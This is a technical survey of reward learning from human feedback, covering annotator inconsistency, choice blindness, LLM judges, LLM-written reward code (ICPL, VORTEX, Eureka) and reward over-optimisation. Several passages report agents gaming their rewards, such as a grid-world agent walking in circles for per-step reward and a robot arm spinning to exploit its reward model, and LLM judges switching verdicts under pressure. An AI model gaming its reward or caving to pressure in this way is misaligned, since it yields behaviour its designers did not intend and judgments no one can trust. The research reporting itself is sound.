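One analysis of PRISM found 44 cases where an annotator scored identical material at least 15 points apart. It concluded that in 25 of these the annotator had no opinion to report, since a routine greeting gives little reason to prefer anything. In 14 others, the annotator seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases illustrate how people contradict themselves, but they can't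 be used to estimate how often this happens.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often an annotator rates the same request inconsistently. It contains three pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request in different words, and annotators rated how harmful each prompt was. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

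### Random error and shared bias

Some errors largely cancel out over many judgments, and others don't. Suppose 90% of people truly prefer answer A to answer B, but 20% of labels flip at random because of slips and lapses of attention. The share of labels that favour A is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels gives a reward gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, about half the true gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2. A still gets the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, and more labels make this ranking more certain. With 25 labels, the majority favours A more than 99% of the time.

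A flip rate of 20% is realistic. If a person has a fixed preference but gives the opposite answer 20% of the time, they will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is the rate *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports.

Smaller gaps can still cause problems when a designer adds the human reward to an environment reward, because halving the gaps has the same effect as halving the human reward's weight. Large gaps also shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a gap of 5 shrinks to 1.36 and a gap of 0.5 to 0.30. Five gains of 0.5 then outweigh one loss of 5, when it should take more than ten. Random error can therefore change which policy is best even though the better option in each comparison still gets the higher reward. A designer who knows the flip rate can correct for it in the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming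 that 10% of answers were random.

Now suppose that no labels flip, but half of all raters pick whichever answer is longer, and B is longer. The share of labels that favour A is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the inferred gap is −0.20. The reward model therefore scores B higher, and collecting 2,500 labels instead of 25 only makes that result more certain. Repeating the question doesn't help. Alpha wouldn't reveal the problem either, because raters who all chose the longer answer would agree perfectly.

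Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The bounded scale may explain some of this, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, removing inconsistent annotators would favour people who find everything harmful, whether or not they judge better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

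### Reasons for choices nobody made

In a psychology experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photograph they chose for the one they had rejected. Most didn't notice and went on to explain why they had chosen the face they were given. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with the kind of comparisons that developers use to train language models.

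Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, they saw a new page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to write a reason. Four times per worker, the page showed the answer they had rejected. It didn't show the other answer or whether the displayed one had been A or B.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. Some may have had doubts they didn't voice, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

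Wu then used language models to work out which answer each reason described, and checked the results by hand:

| What the reason described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself ("This is not the answer I selected") | 9% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Nothing specific ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When later shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

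The experiment shows that people can give a detailed reason for a choice they never made, and that asking for a reason is a poor way to catch a mix-up. The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not an error rate for preference data, because annotation tools don't normally swap answers. The reasons still had some value, since 69 (62%) of the 111 that described one answer in particular without reporting a swap fitted the person's real choice.

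Even a reason that fits the choice may not be what caused it. Wu cites an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. They talked about differences in quality that didn't exist.

A false reason does the most harm to methods that rely on it exclusively. The strict version of ReCouPLe trains the reward model to treat everything the person didn't mention as irrelevant, so an invented reason teaches it the wrong feature and makes it less likely to learn the right one. A vague reason does less harm, as long as the program doesn't count it as additional evidence for the same answer. A designer can reduce the risk by keeping both clips on screen while the person writes and by testing the reason on a new pair. If someone says they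 chose a clip because the robot kept clear of the chair, they should also prefer a slow robot that stays clear of the furniture to a fast one that brushes past it.

### Language models told that they chose differently

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, including DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Each model chose the better of two answers and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

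Unlike the human participants, the models still had their own explanation in context. When Wu had them first state only their choice, without an explanation, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but argued that the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. (This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the test for two others.) Designers who use one of the tested models as a judge should keep other people's opinions out of the prompt, though newer models may be harder to sway.

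### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In a third experiment, Wu swapped some of the labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and trained reward models on it. The table shows the results for the smaller of two models, measured on test pairs with unaltered labels. A changed verdict is one that differs from that of a model trained without swaps.

| Labels swapped at random | Fall in accuracy | Changed verdicts |
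|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The average reward gap between the better and the worse answer shrank much faster than accuracy. It halved with about 16% of the labels swapped for this model, and about 33% for a larger one. Wu concludes that developers could miss serious damage because they usually check accuracy. That is convincing with 10% of labels swapped, where accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but less so with 30%. The gap shrinking faster than accuracy is also roughly what the earlier calculation predicts, because random flips shrink the gaps but mostly preserve the order of the answers, and accuracy depends only on that order.

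The swapped labels did affect which answers the reward models selected. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. As the share of swapped labels rose, the selected answers got worse, and at 50% they were no better than random picks. Wu judged quality with the reward model trained on unswapped labels, which gives that model an advantage in the comparison. Wu also notes that every reward model's own score for its pick kept rising as the number of candidates grew. A rising score is no evidence of better answers, because under any scoring method the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32.

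Errors did more harm when they fell on close calls. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, 40% of verdicts changed, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. This is worrying because people are less consistent on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in each group, and people who merely guess get about half right, so real errors on close calls should do less damage.

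### Judgments that depend on the agent's current skill

A person may also judge the same behaviour differently because the agent has improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (James MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) reported that whether trainers praise or criticise an action depends partly on the learner's current policy. For example, a trainer might praise a cooking agent for reaching the cutting board with an onion if it usually wanders about, but not if it has usually delivered the salad by then.

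Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is the return from an action minus the current policy's average return from the same state. Suppose an action leads to a return of 100. If the current policy averages 60, the advantage is +40 and the trainer is right to approve. If the policy averages 130 after more training, the same action has an advantage of −30 and the trainer is right to disapprove.

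A reward model that treats a trainer's earlier approval and later disapproval of an action as labels for a fixed reward will average them to +5 and learn almost nothing. COACH instead uses each judgment to make the action more or less likely under the current policy, and doesn't store it as a permanent reward. If an engineer measured the trainer's consistency over time, the change in judgment would look like error.

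Comparisons have an advantage over ratings when training takes many rounds. If both clips start from the same state, the person holds them to the same standard, which cancels out when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one clip's total from the other's. The standard doesn't cancel out in ratings, though R4 lets a rater redefine the classes as the agent improves.

### Disagreement over values

Raters can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60% of people want a robot to stay clear of the furniture and 40% want it to be fast, and each person chooses consistently. A single reward model fitted to their choices gives clearance a reward ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher than speed, a mild preference that none of them holds. An agent that maximises this reward will always choose clearance, so the 40% who want speed never get it.

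The same labels could come from people who all slightly prefer clearance but often waver. Asking each person the same question again separates the two cases, because people with firm but different values will repeat their answers, while people who waver will often change theirs.

Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the misunderstanding. Separate reward models may be justified when people's values differ, but a misunderstood question needs rewording. Interviewing annotators about how they read the instructions can help show whether a disagreement comes from their values or from the wording.

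### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Instead of removing unreliable raters, a designer can give their answers less weight. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate a reliability σ for each rater together with the reward. They multiply the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by σ, which does the same job as Jeon and colleagues' β:

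P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x) × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Here x is information about the rater, such as age or education. With a gap of 1, a rater with σ = 2 picks A 88% of the time and one with σ = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. σ is negative for a rater who tends to pick the worse answer.

Doubling every σ and halving every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so Liu and colleagues fix part of σ in advance. Their algorithm then alternates between improving the reward and improving σ, holding the other constant. They prove that this approaches the right values, but only if it starts close enough to them.

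A cautious way to choose between answers is to calculate a confidence interval for each one's estimated reward and pick the answer with the highest lower limit. If one answer has an estimated reward of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another 1.6 ± 0.4, this rule picks the second, because its lower limit is 1.2 and the first one's is 0.5. These intervals reflect the uncertainty from having few labels, but not a bias that all the raters share.

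A more serious weakness is that the method assumes one correct reward for everyone. If most raters want clearance and a minority wants speed, the minority can get a negative σ. Liu and colleagues describe raters with a negative σ as non-expert or even adversarial. When x includes age or gender, the model could treat an entire group as unreliable for disagreeing with the majority.

Personal characteristics may also be a poor guide to reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables in PluriHarms explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators. Repeating some questions measures a person's consistency directly. In the translation study, keeping the half of the raters who were more consistent on repeated questions nearly doubled agreement on ratings, from 0.28 to 0.51. But repeating questions takes time, filtering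 out raters discards usable labels, and a rater who always picks the longer answer can easily pass the check.

### Language models that correct human feedback

In *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Nazir and Banerjee (2025) propose having a language model check each human judgment for bias. They tested this method, LLM-HFBF ("LLM-aided human feedback bias flagging"), in a simulated motorway, where an agent drives one of 50 cars for up to 40 steps.

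At each step, the language model, a version of Mistral with about 7 billion parameters, receives the state, the action, the environment reward, whether the car crashed, summary figures about the drive, and the human score. It keeps the score or labels it biased and replaces it. The agent then trains on the environment reward plus the resulting score.

In Nazir and Banerjee's study, fixed rules rather than people produced the "human" scores. One set was balanced, one was aggressive, and one was what they call conservative.

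| Source of the extra reward | Average return | Steps driven |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced rules | 28.5 | 40.0 |
| Aggressive rules | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| "Conservative" rules | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Aggressive rules, through a fitted reward model | 24.3 | 32.8 |
| Language model alone | 28.5 | 40.0 |
| Aggressive rules, corrected by the language model | 28.5 | 40.0 |

Both biased sets of rules that Nazir and Banerjee tested, including the conservative one, penalise braking when a collision is possible and reward speeding up. These biases aren't minor, although Nazir and Banerjee conclude that even minor biases greatly reduce performance and that the language model can correct them. M3HF's false praise was a much milder test.

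The results also don't establish that the corrections were accurate. The language model earned the same return when it ignored the rules and supplied all the scores itself, so it could have reached 28.5 by replacing every score. Nazir and Banerjee don't report how many scores it replaced or how often it was right. They tried the correction only on the aggressive rules in the standard motorway. They also didn't include an agent trained on the environment reward alone, which might have reached 28.5 without any feedback. The fitted reward model is more promising because it limited the damage from the same aggressive rules without a language model, perhaps by smoothing out some of the worst scores.

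A language model can also treat an unusual preference as a bias. In the one example that Nazir and Banerjee print, the model raises a score from 0.0 to 0.3 after noting that the environment reward was positive and the car hadn't crashed. If people want something that the environment reward leaves out, such as a larger distance from other cars, this kind of correction could remove that preference from the scores.

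*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some evidence of how often a model would be wrong to overrule people. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they were the authority on what they preferred. A language model that saw the same answers and the stored information about each participant predicted their strong preferences correctly only 60% of the time, and it chose the personalised answer much more often than they did. If it had corrected their feedback, it would have reversed about four in ten of their strong preferences, mostly in favour of the personalised answer.

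## Rewards written by language models compared with learned reward models

A learned reward model starts with no information about the task, so it has to learn everything from people's judgments, including their errors. A language model has already been trained on text about robots, doors and kitchens, so it can write a usable reward from a description of the task, and people only have to correct that reward. Which approach makes better use of people's time depends on how much correction the written reward needs and how badly each kind of reward fails when it is wrong.

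### Rewards as code

The language model receives a description of the task and a list of the variables the simulator exposes. It returns a short program, which the simulator runs at every time step to compute the reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses grid worlds, where the variables include the agent's position, what it is carrying and how many steps have passed. A program might add 0.2 when the agent picks up a key. It can also store information until the end of the episode, so it gives the bonus only once. Before training starts, the system runs the program on dummy inputs. If the program crashes, the language model gets the error message and up to three more attempts.

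M3HF's language model can only fill in prepared templates, whereas a language model that writes the reward as a program can use any formula. This freedom lets it express what a person wants in more ways, but also makes more kinds of mistakes possible.

Two methods presented in 2024 made this approach well known. Text2Reward generates reward code from a task description and a compact summary of the environment. Eureka adds a search in which GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions and an agent trains on each. The function whose agent did best on the task's own measure of success goes back to GPT-4 for revision, along with a record of the training. Eureka therefore needs a formula for success, even a sparse one, and can't be used for a task such as jumping like a human, which has no such formula.

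### Choosing among behaviours

In-context preference learning (ICPL) replaces Eureka's success score with a person's choice. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, describe a method that fits no network to the choices. It works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the environment's code and writes six reward functions.
2. An agent trains on each function, and the system makes a video of each trained agent.
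3. A person picks the best video and the worst.
4. GPT-4 receives the reward functions behind those two videos, the values that each of their terms took during training, and a summary of how the winning functions have changed since the first round. It then writes six new functions.

After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. Finding the best of six videos takes five pairwise comparisons and finding the worst of the other five takes four, so five rounds take 45. The final choice takes four more, for a total of 49.

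Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three methods that learn a reward model from comparisons: PEBBLE, SURF and PrefPPO. PrefPPO trains its policy on recent experience only. They used nine simulated robotics tasks, and a program made all the preference choices. All the methods did equally well on the two easiest tasks. The table shows scores for five of the other seven, measured by each task's sparse reward.

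| Method | Comparisons | Ant, running | Humanoid, running | Arm, opening a cabinet | Shadow hand | Allegro hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 49 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PrefPPO | 15,000 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| PEBBLE | 15,000 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| SURF | 15,000 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 without feedback | 0 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 1.00 | 9.5 | 23.9 |
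| ICPL | 49 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 1.00 | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| Eureka | 0, uses the sparse reward | 10.9 | 9.1 | 1.00 | 11.5 | 25.3 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than learned reward models. This seems to understate the difference, since the reward models did worse than ICPL on all seven tasks even with about 300 times as many comparisons.

In the row without feedback, GPT-4 wrote 30 reward functions with no information about which of them worked, and the best of these also beat every reward model trained on 15,000 comparisons. Most of ICPL's lead on the two robot hands therefore comes from GPT-4's prior knowledge and its access to the environment's code, which the reward models did not have. The tasks and their hand-written rewards are also public, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data. The gain from preferences, which is the difference between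 the row without feedback and the ICPL row, is large for the ant and the Shadow hand and small for the Allegro hand.

The scoring also favours ICPL. Each figure is the highest from five experiments, and each ICPL experiment trains 30 agents, so ICPL's score is the best of 150. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ICPL also leads when they average over rounds.

ICPL needs fewer human judgments than PEBBLE, but each one takes more computing time because people compare fully trained agents. *ICPL* (2024), the preprint of the same work, lists as a limitation that people wait several hours between rounds. A person comparing clips for PEBBLE can answer the next question immediately.

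Some of the 49 comparisons may be unnecessary. A version of ICPL that gave GPT-4 only the winning reward functions, without the losing ones or the history, did about as well on most tasks, but much worse on the cabinet task. Not asking people to pick the worst video would reduce the count to 29.

### ICPL with real people

Five volunteers repeated the experiment on five of the tasks, with the newer GPT-4o writing the rewards. On the ant, agents trained using the volunteers' choices scored 11.1, compared with 9.4 without feedback and 12.0 with simulated choices. On the Shadow hand, they scored 10.7, compared with 9.5 without feedback and 13.2 with simulated choices. On the humanoid and the Allegro hand, the volunteers' choices made almost no difference. GPT-4 wrote the rewards for the scores without feedback, so the newer model may explain part of the gains.

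Yu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.4% over no feedback. Much of that average comes from a quadcopter task in which the score rose from −0.041 to −0.018. The improvement is 55% only because both scores are close to zero, and it is tiny compared with the spread between runs, about 0.3. The other four tasks improved by an average of about 9%.

The volunteers didn't train any reward models, so it's unknown how PEBBLE or SURF would have done with the same people. The researchers also left out a four-legged robot that had to follow random commands, because viewers couldn't tell from the video whether it was obeying. A person labelling clips for a reward model would have had the same trouble.

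The strongest evidence for ICPL comes from making a humanoid robot jump like a person, a task with no formula for success. GPT-4o's rewards often produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. It left the ground, so this would have counted as a jump by a simple measure. The volunteer rejected it in the first round and chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but failed to take off. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. In the *ICPL* preprint, 17 of 20 new viewers preferred this jump to the best of 180 produced without feedback. They all compared the same two videos, so the vote shows that this jump was better but not how reliably ICPL produces jumps this good.

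A comparison can also keep a failed attempt that is worth improving. In the first round, the volunteer chose a failed jump because it was a better starting point, while Eureka would have discarded it because it selects by success score.

### VORTEX: keeping the base reward

When a language model rewrites the whole reward, it can lose something the old one got right. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) consider organisations that have spent years refining an objective and now want to adjust it. In their main example, a health programme serves 800 pregnant women and can call 400 of them each week for 50 weeks. The weekly reward is 0.8 for each woman who is engaged with health services and 0.2 for each who isn't. A planner then asks for something this formula leaves out, such as slightly favouring women on low incomes.

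VORTEX leaves the base reward alone and lets the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write only a shaping reward, which consists of six numbers. There is one each for high and low income, high and low education, and older and younger age. Each round has four steps:

1. Gemini chooses the six numbers, which the prompt says to keep small, for example between −0.02 and +0.02.
2. An existing solver computes the best policy for the base reward plus the shaping reward.
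3. A program compares the result with the previous round, both on the base reward and on the share of calls that went to the favoured group. It puts the changes and a suggestion into words.
4. The system appends this text to the prompt for the next round.

VORTEX tracks both the base reward and the preference, whereas M3HF's check lowers a comment's weight whenever the environment return falls. In VORTEX, a small loss on the base reward doesn't count against the preference if it comes with a large gain in coverage. But this works only for measurable preferences, such as one about the share of calls that go to a group.

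In simulation, the unshaped policy gave 22% of calls to women on low incomes. When the planner asked to favour them, their share rose to 75%. Xiong and Tambe count this as a success, though the planner had asked for only a slight preference and the target in the prompt was 50%. They also compared VORTEX with the Decision-Language Model (DLM), in which the language model writes the whole reward. Over five rounds, VORTEX lost a little of the base reward and then stayed stable, while DLM fluctuated and at one point lost much more. This comparison is good evidence for limiting what the language model may change.

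It is less clear that the verbal feedback helps. In a published log of a run that favours older women, Gemini's first answer raised their share from 47.6% to 53.3% and lowered the base reward by 0.7%. The feedback included a statement that the run had met the 50% target, followed by advice to increase the bonus "to reach 50% coverage". Gemini then returned the same six numbers as before. The base reward still changed slightly in the second round, so differences of that size must be random variation, and verbal feedback about them describes noise.

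Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX converges to a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The proof assumes that the verbal feedback points, on average, in the direction that improves the combined objective. That assumption is most of what needs to be shown, and the log gives a reason to doubt it. Pareto optimality is also a weak guarantee here, because a policy that maximises the base reward and ignores the planner is normally Pareto-optimal too.

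These results support keeping the base reward separate. But the planner provides only the first sentence and programs produce everything after it, so the results aren't evidence about comments that people give round by round.

### Rewards written without human feedback

Wang, Tang and colleagues took people out of the process and studied when a reward written by a language model fails. They used nine grid worlds, such as DoorKey, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 either wrote a reward once or revised it up to three times after training runs of 500 episodes. Every agent then trained for 3,000 episodes on the final reward. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

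| Task | No added reward | Written once | Written and revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

An added reward helped most where the agent almost never succeeded without one and the task had clear intermediate steps. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent already reached the goal fairly often, and it did worse with the added reward. The drop is clear for rewards that were written once and not revised. With revised rewards, the drops of 10 and 4 points are small enough to be due to chance, given ten runs each.

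Haiku's rewards averaged 58.3% success on DoorKey, but some solved the task and others failed almost completely. The researchers trained agents on five of the rewards with five random seeds each, and the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. A designer who asks for only one reward therefore risks getting one that fails. Asking for three and keeping the one that did best in a short test raised success to 92.3%.

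### What goes wrong in the code

Wang, Tang and colleagues found two common faults in the rewards written once. One is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey program gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, so the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The other is getting details of the environment wrong, such as confusing the number for "pick up" with the number for "drop", or reading a variable that doesn't exist. Less often, the bonuses were too small to make a difference.

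The revision loop uses simple rules to detect these faults. If the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate below 20%, a program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate below 10%, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model then gets its previous code, the measurements, the warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes.

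The fixed list probably helped more than the warnings. On KeyCorridor, the success rate was 11.5% when the language model received only the measurements, 70.7% when it also received the list, and 86.7% when it received the warnings as well. The increase from 70.7% to 86.7% is too small to distinguish from chance, so general advice about how rewards go wrong may be nearly as useful as a diagnosis of the particular reward.

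The warnings sometimes did harm. In a small test with three runs per version, removing the warning about unearned reward raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The warning rule could not work on two simulated running robots because these tasks have no success signal. The program recorded a success rate of zero even when a person watching would have seen the robot running well. It therefore warned the language model every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

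A stricter experiment reduces the credit due to revision. The researchers gave three language models a full description of the environment and the list of common mistakes from the start, then compared each model's first reward with its revised one:

| Language model | DoorKey, first reward | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first reward | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
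| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The results also vary considerably, since Haiku's revised rewards scored 46.5% on KeyCorridor here and 86.7% in the main experiment. A better prompt and a stronger model produced much of the improvement that had seemed to come from revision, and the programs no longer contained mistakes about the environment. This suggests describing the environment carefully before spending time on several rounds of feedback.

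### Over-optimisation of learned reward models

Agents exploit errors in learned reward models too. A reward model is fairly accurate for behaviour like the clips people have judged. But training searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, and a prediction can be high either because the behaviour is good or because the prediction is wrong. A more intensive search finds more of these overestimates.

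Suppose an agent could behave in ten ways, whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of quality. On average, the behaviour with the highest score will score about 2.2 above the mean, but only 1.1 of that is true quality. With a thousand behaviours, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. In this example, a longer search still improves the behaviour, though half of the apparent gain is error.

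A learned reward model's errors grow as behaviour moves away from the clips people judged. A search for high scores then favours unfamiliar behaviour, and true quality can fall while the score keeps rising. In an experiment by Tien and colleagues, a robot arm learned to fold up and spin because its reward model overrated that behaviour.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models. A large reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. When the researchers optimised answers against a small reward model, the large one's score rose at first and then fell. If they picked the best of several answers, it followed roughly

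true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original policy's, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. More labels and larger reward models delayed the decline.

The problem still appeared in Wu's 2026 experiment with swapped labels, where the reward models' scores for the answers they selected kept rising with the number of candidates, even when those answers were no better than random picks.

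New comparisons during training are one remedy, as Christiano and colleagues found, but they need people's attention throughout.

The agent that walked in circles in DoorKey exploited a fault in a written reward, much as the spinning arm exploited one in a learned reward. The fault in the written reward is easier to find and fix, because anyone who reads the DoorKey program can see that it gives 0.02 per step and delete that line. The fault in the arm's reward model is spread over thousands of network weights, so correcting it requires collecting more comparisons and training again.

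### The two routes side by side

| | Learned reward model | Reward written by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments needed | Usually hundreds or thousands | None to write a first version, and about 50 for ICPL's five rounds |
| Named state variables | Not needed, since the model can learn from images | Needed, such as positions or what the agent is carrying |
| Environment reward | Not needed | Not needed if people judge the results, as in ICPL. Eureka, VORTEX and M3HF all use one |
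| Inspection and correction | Hard to read. People correct it with more judgments | Easy to read. A designer can edit one term, but needs a new training run to see the effect |
| Unfamiliar cases | The score may be badly wrong, and nothing in the score reveals it | The formula applies as before, but ignores anything its writer left out |

The main limit on written rewards is that they need named variables. A program can reward a robot for keeping half a metre from a chair only if the simulator provides the chair's position. A real robot with a camera first needs a system that finds chairs, and that system's errors become errors in the reward. A learned reward model can work directly from the images, but it may rely on the wrong feature, as the colour-matching models did in Hwang and colleagues' test with two cubes.

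Written rewards also suit some preferences better than others. "Stay clear of the chair" translates easily into code, but a natural jump is hard to describe in a formula beforehand. ICPL produced one by combining the two approaches. Volunteers compared videos, and GPT-4o used their choices to write the reward as code.

Wang and colleagues never tested M3HF against a reward model learned from preferences, so it doesn't help to choose between the routes. Their kitchen results show that a person's comments can improve on the environment reward and on some hand-written additions to it, but the same person might have done as well by comparing clips for the same length of time. ICPL was compared with learned reward models, but only with simulated judges.

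### Training on the text itself

Both methods reduce a person's writing to a number. When the agent is itself a language model, it can instead read a criticism of its answer, write a better one, and learn from the improvement.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), in which a model answers a question, receives a critique and revises its answer. Critiques are available only during training, so the model has to learn to answer well on its first attempt. The paper proposes two ways to teach it to do so.

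In self-distillation, the model learns to give its revised answer to the original question without seeing the critique. Each revised answer's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If one of four first attempts was right, that average is 0.25. A correct revision then gets a weight of 0.75, which makes it more likely in future, and a wrong one gets −0.25. If the critiques led to four correct revisions, subtracting the revisions' own average instead would make every weight zero, and the model would learn nothing even though three of its four first attempts had failed.

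In feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the critique. A single reward indicates only that an answer was wrong, whereas the critique usually explains where and why. After training, the model can also criticise and revise its own answers.

Song, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared both methods with GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several answers and rewards each one relative to the group's average. In one version of GRPO, the model also saw critiques and revised its answers. The table gives the results for first answers, written without critiques. Scores are the fraction correct, except for LitBench, a creative writing test scored from 1 to 10.

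| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Shortest Path | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| MATH500 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| LitBench | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

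On two of the three puzzles, showing the model critiques during ordinary reinforcement learning didn't improve its first answers, though it learned to use a critique when it had one. Both new methods more than doubled the score on those puzzles. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, about one problem out of 30 on AIME.

Replacing each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct made self-distillation do worse on both tests the researchers tried, Knights and Knaves and MATH500.

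All the critiques came from a language model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the model being trained. A critique from such a model can help far more than a person's comment that "this seems wrong". It can contain much of the solution, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge.

### Learning from a group of failed answers

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to solve a problem with GRPO. If all the sampled answers to a question fail, which is most likely when the question is hard, their rewards all equal the group's average and the model learns nothing from that question.

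The GOLF method puts the failed answers and their critiques into one prompt and asks the model for new attempts, which can combine good ideas from different failed answers. If very few or none of the original answers succeeded, GOLF replaces one of the failures with a successful new attempt. In a group of eight answers that all failed, this raises the average reward from 0 to 0.125, so the new answer gets a weight of 0.875 and each remaining failure gets −0.125. The model also trains on the revision task, which improves the answers it can supply later.

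Huang and colleagues tested GOLF on chat, instruction following and creative writing, with GPT-4o as the judge. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GOLF reached an average score of 50.2. The best competing method, Critique-GRPO, which also uses critiques but revises each answer separately, reached 40.9. With Qwen-3-8B, GOLF scored 69.3 and the best competing method scored 67.1. GOLF also matched a method that uses only numerical rewards in fewer than half as many training steps.

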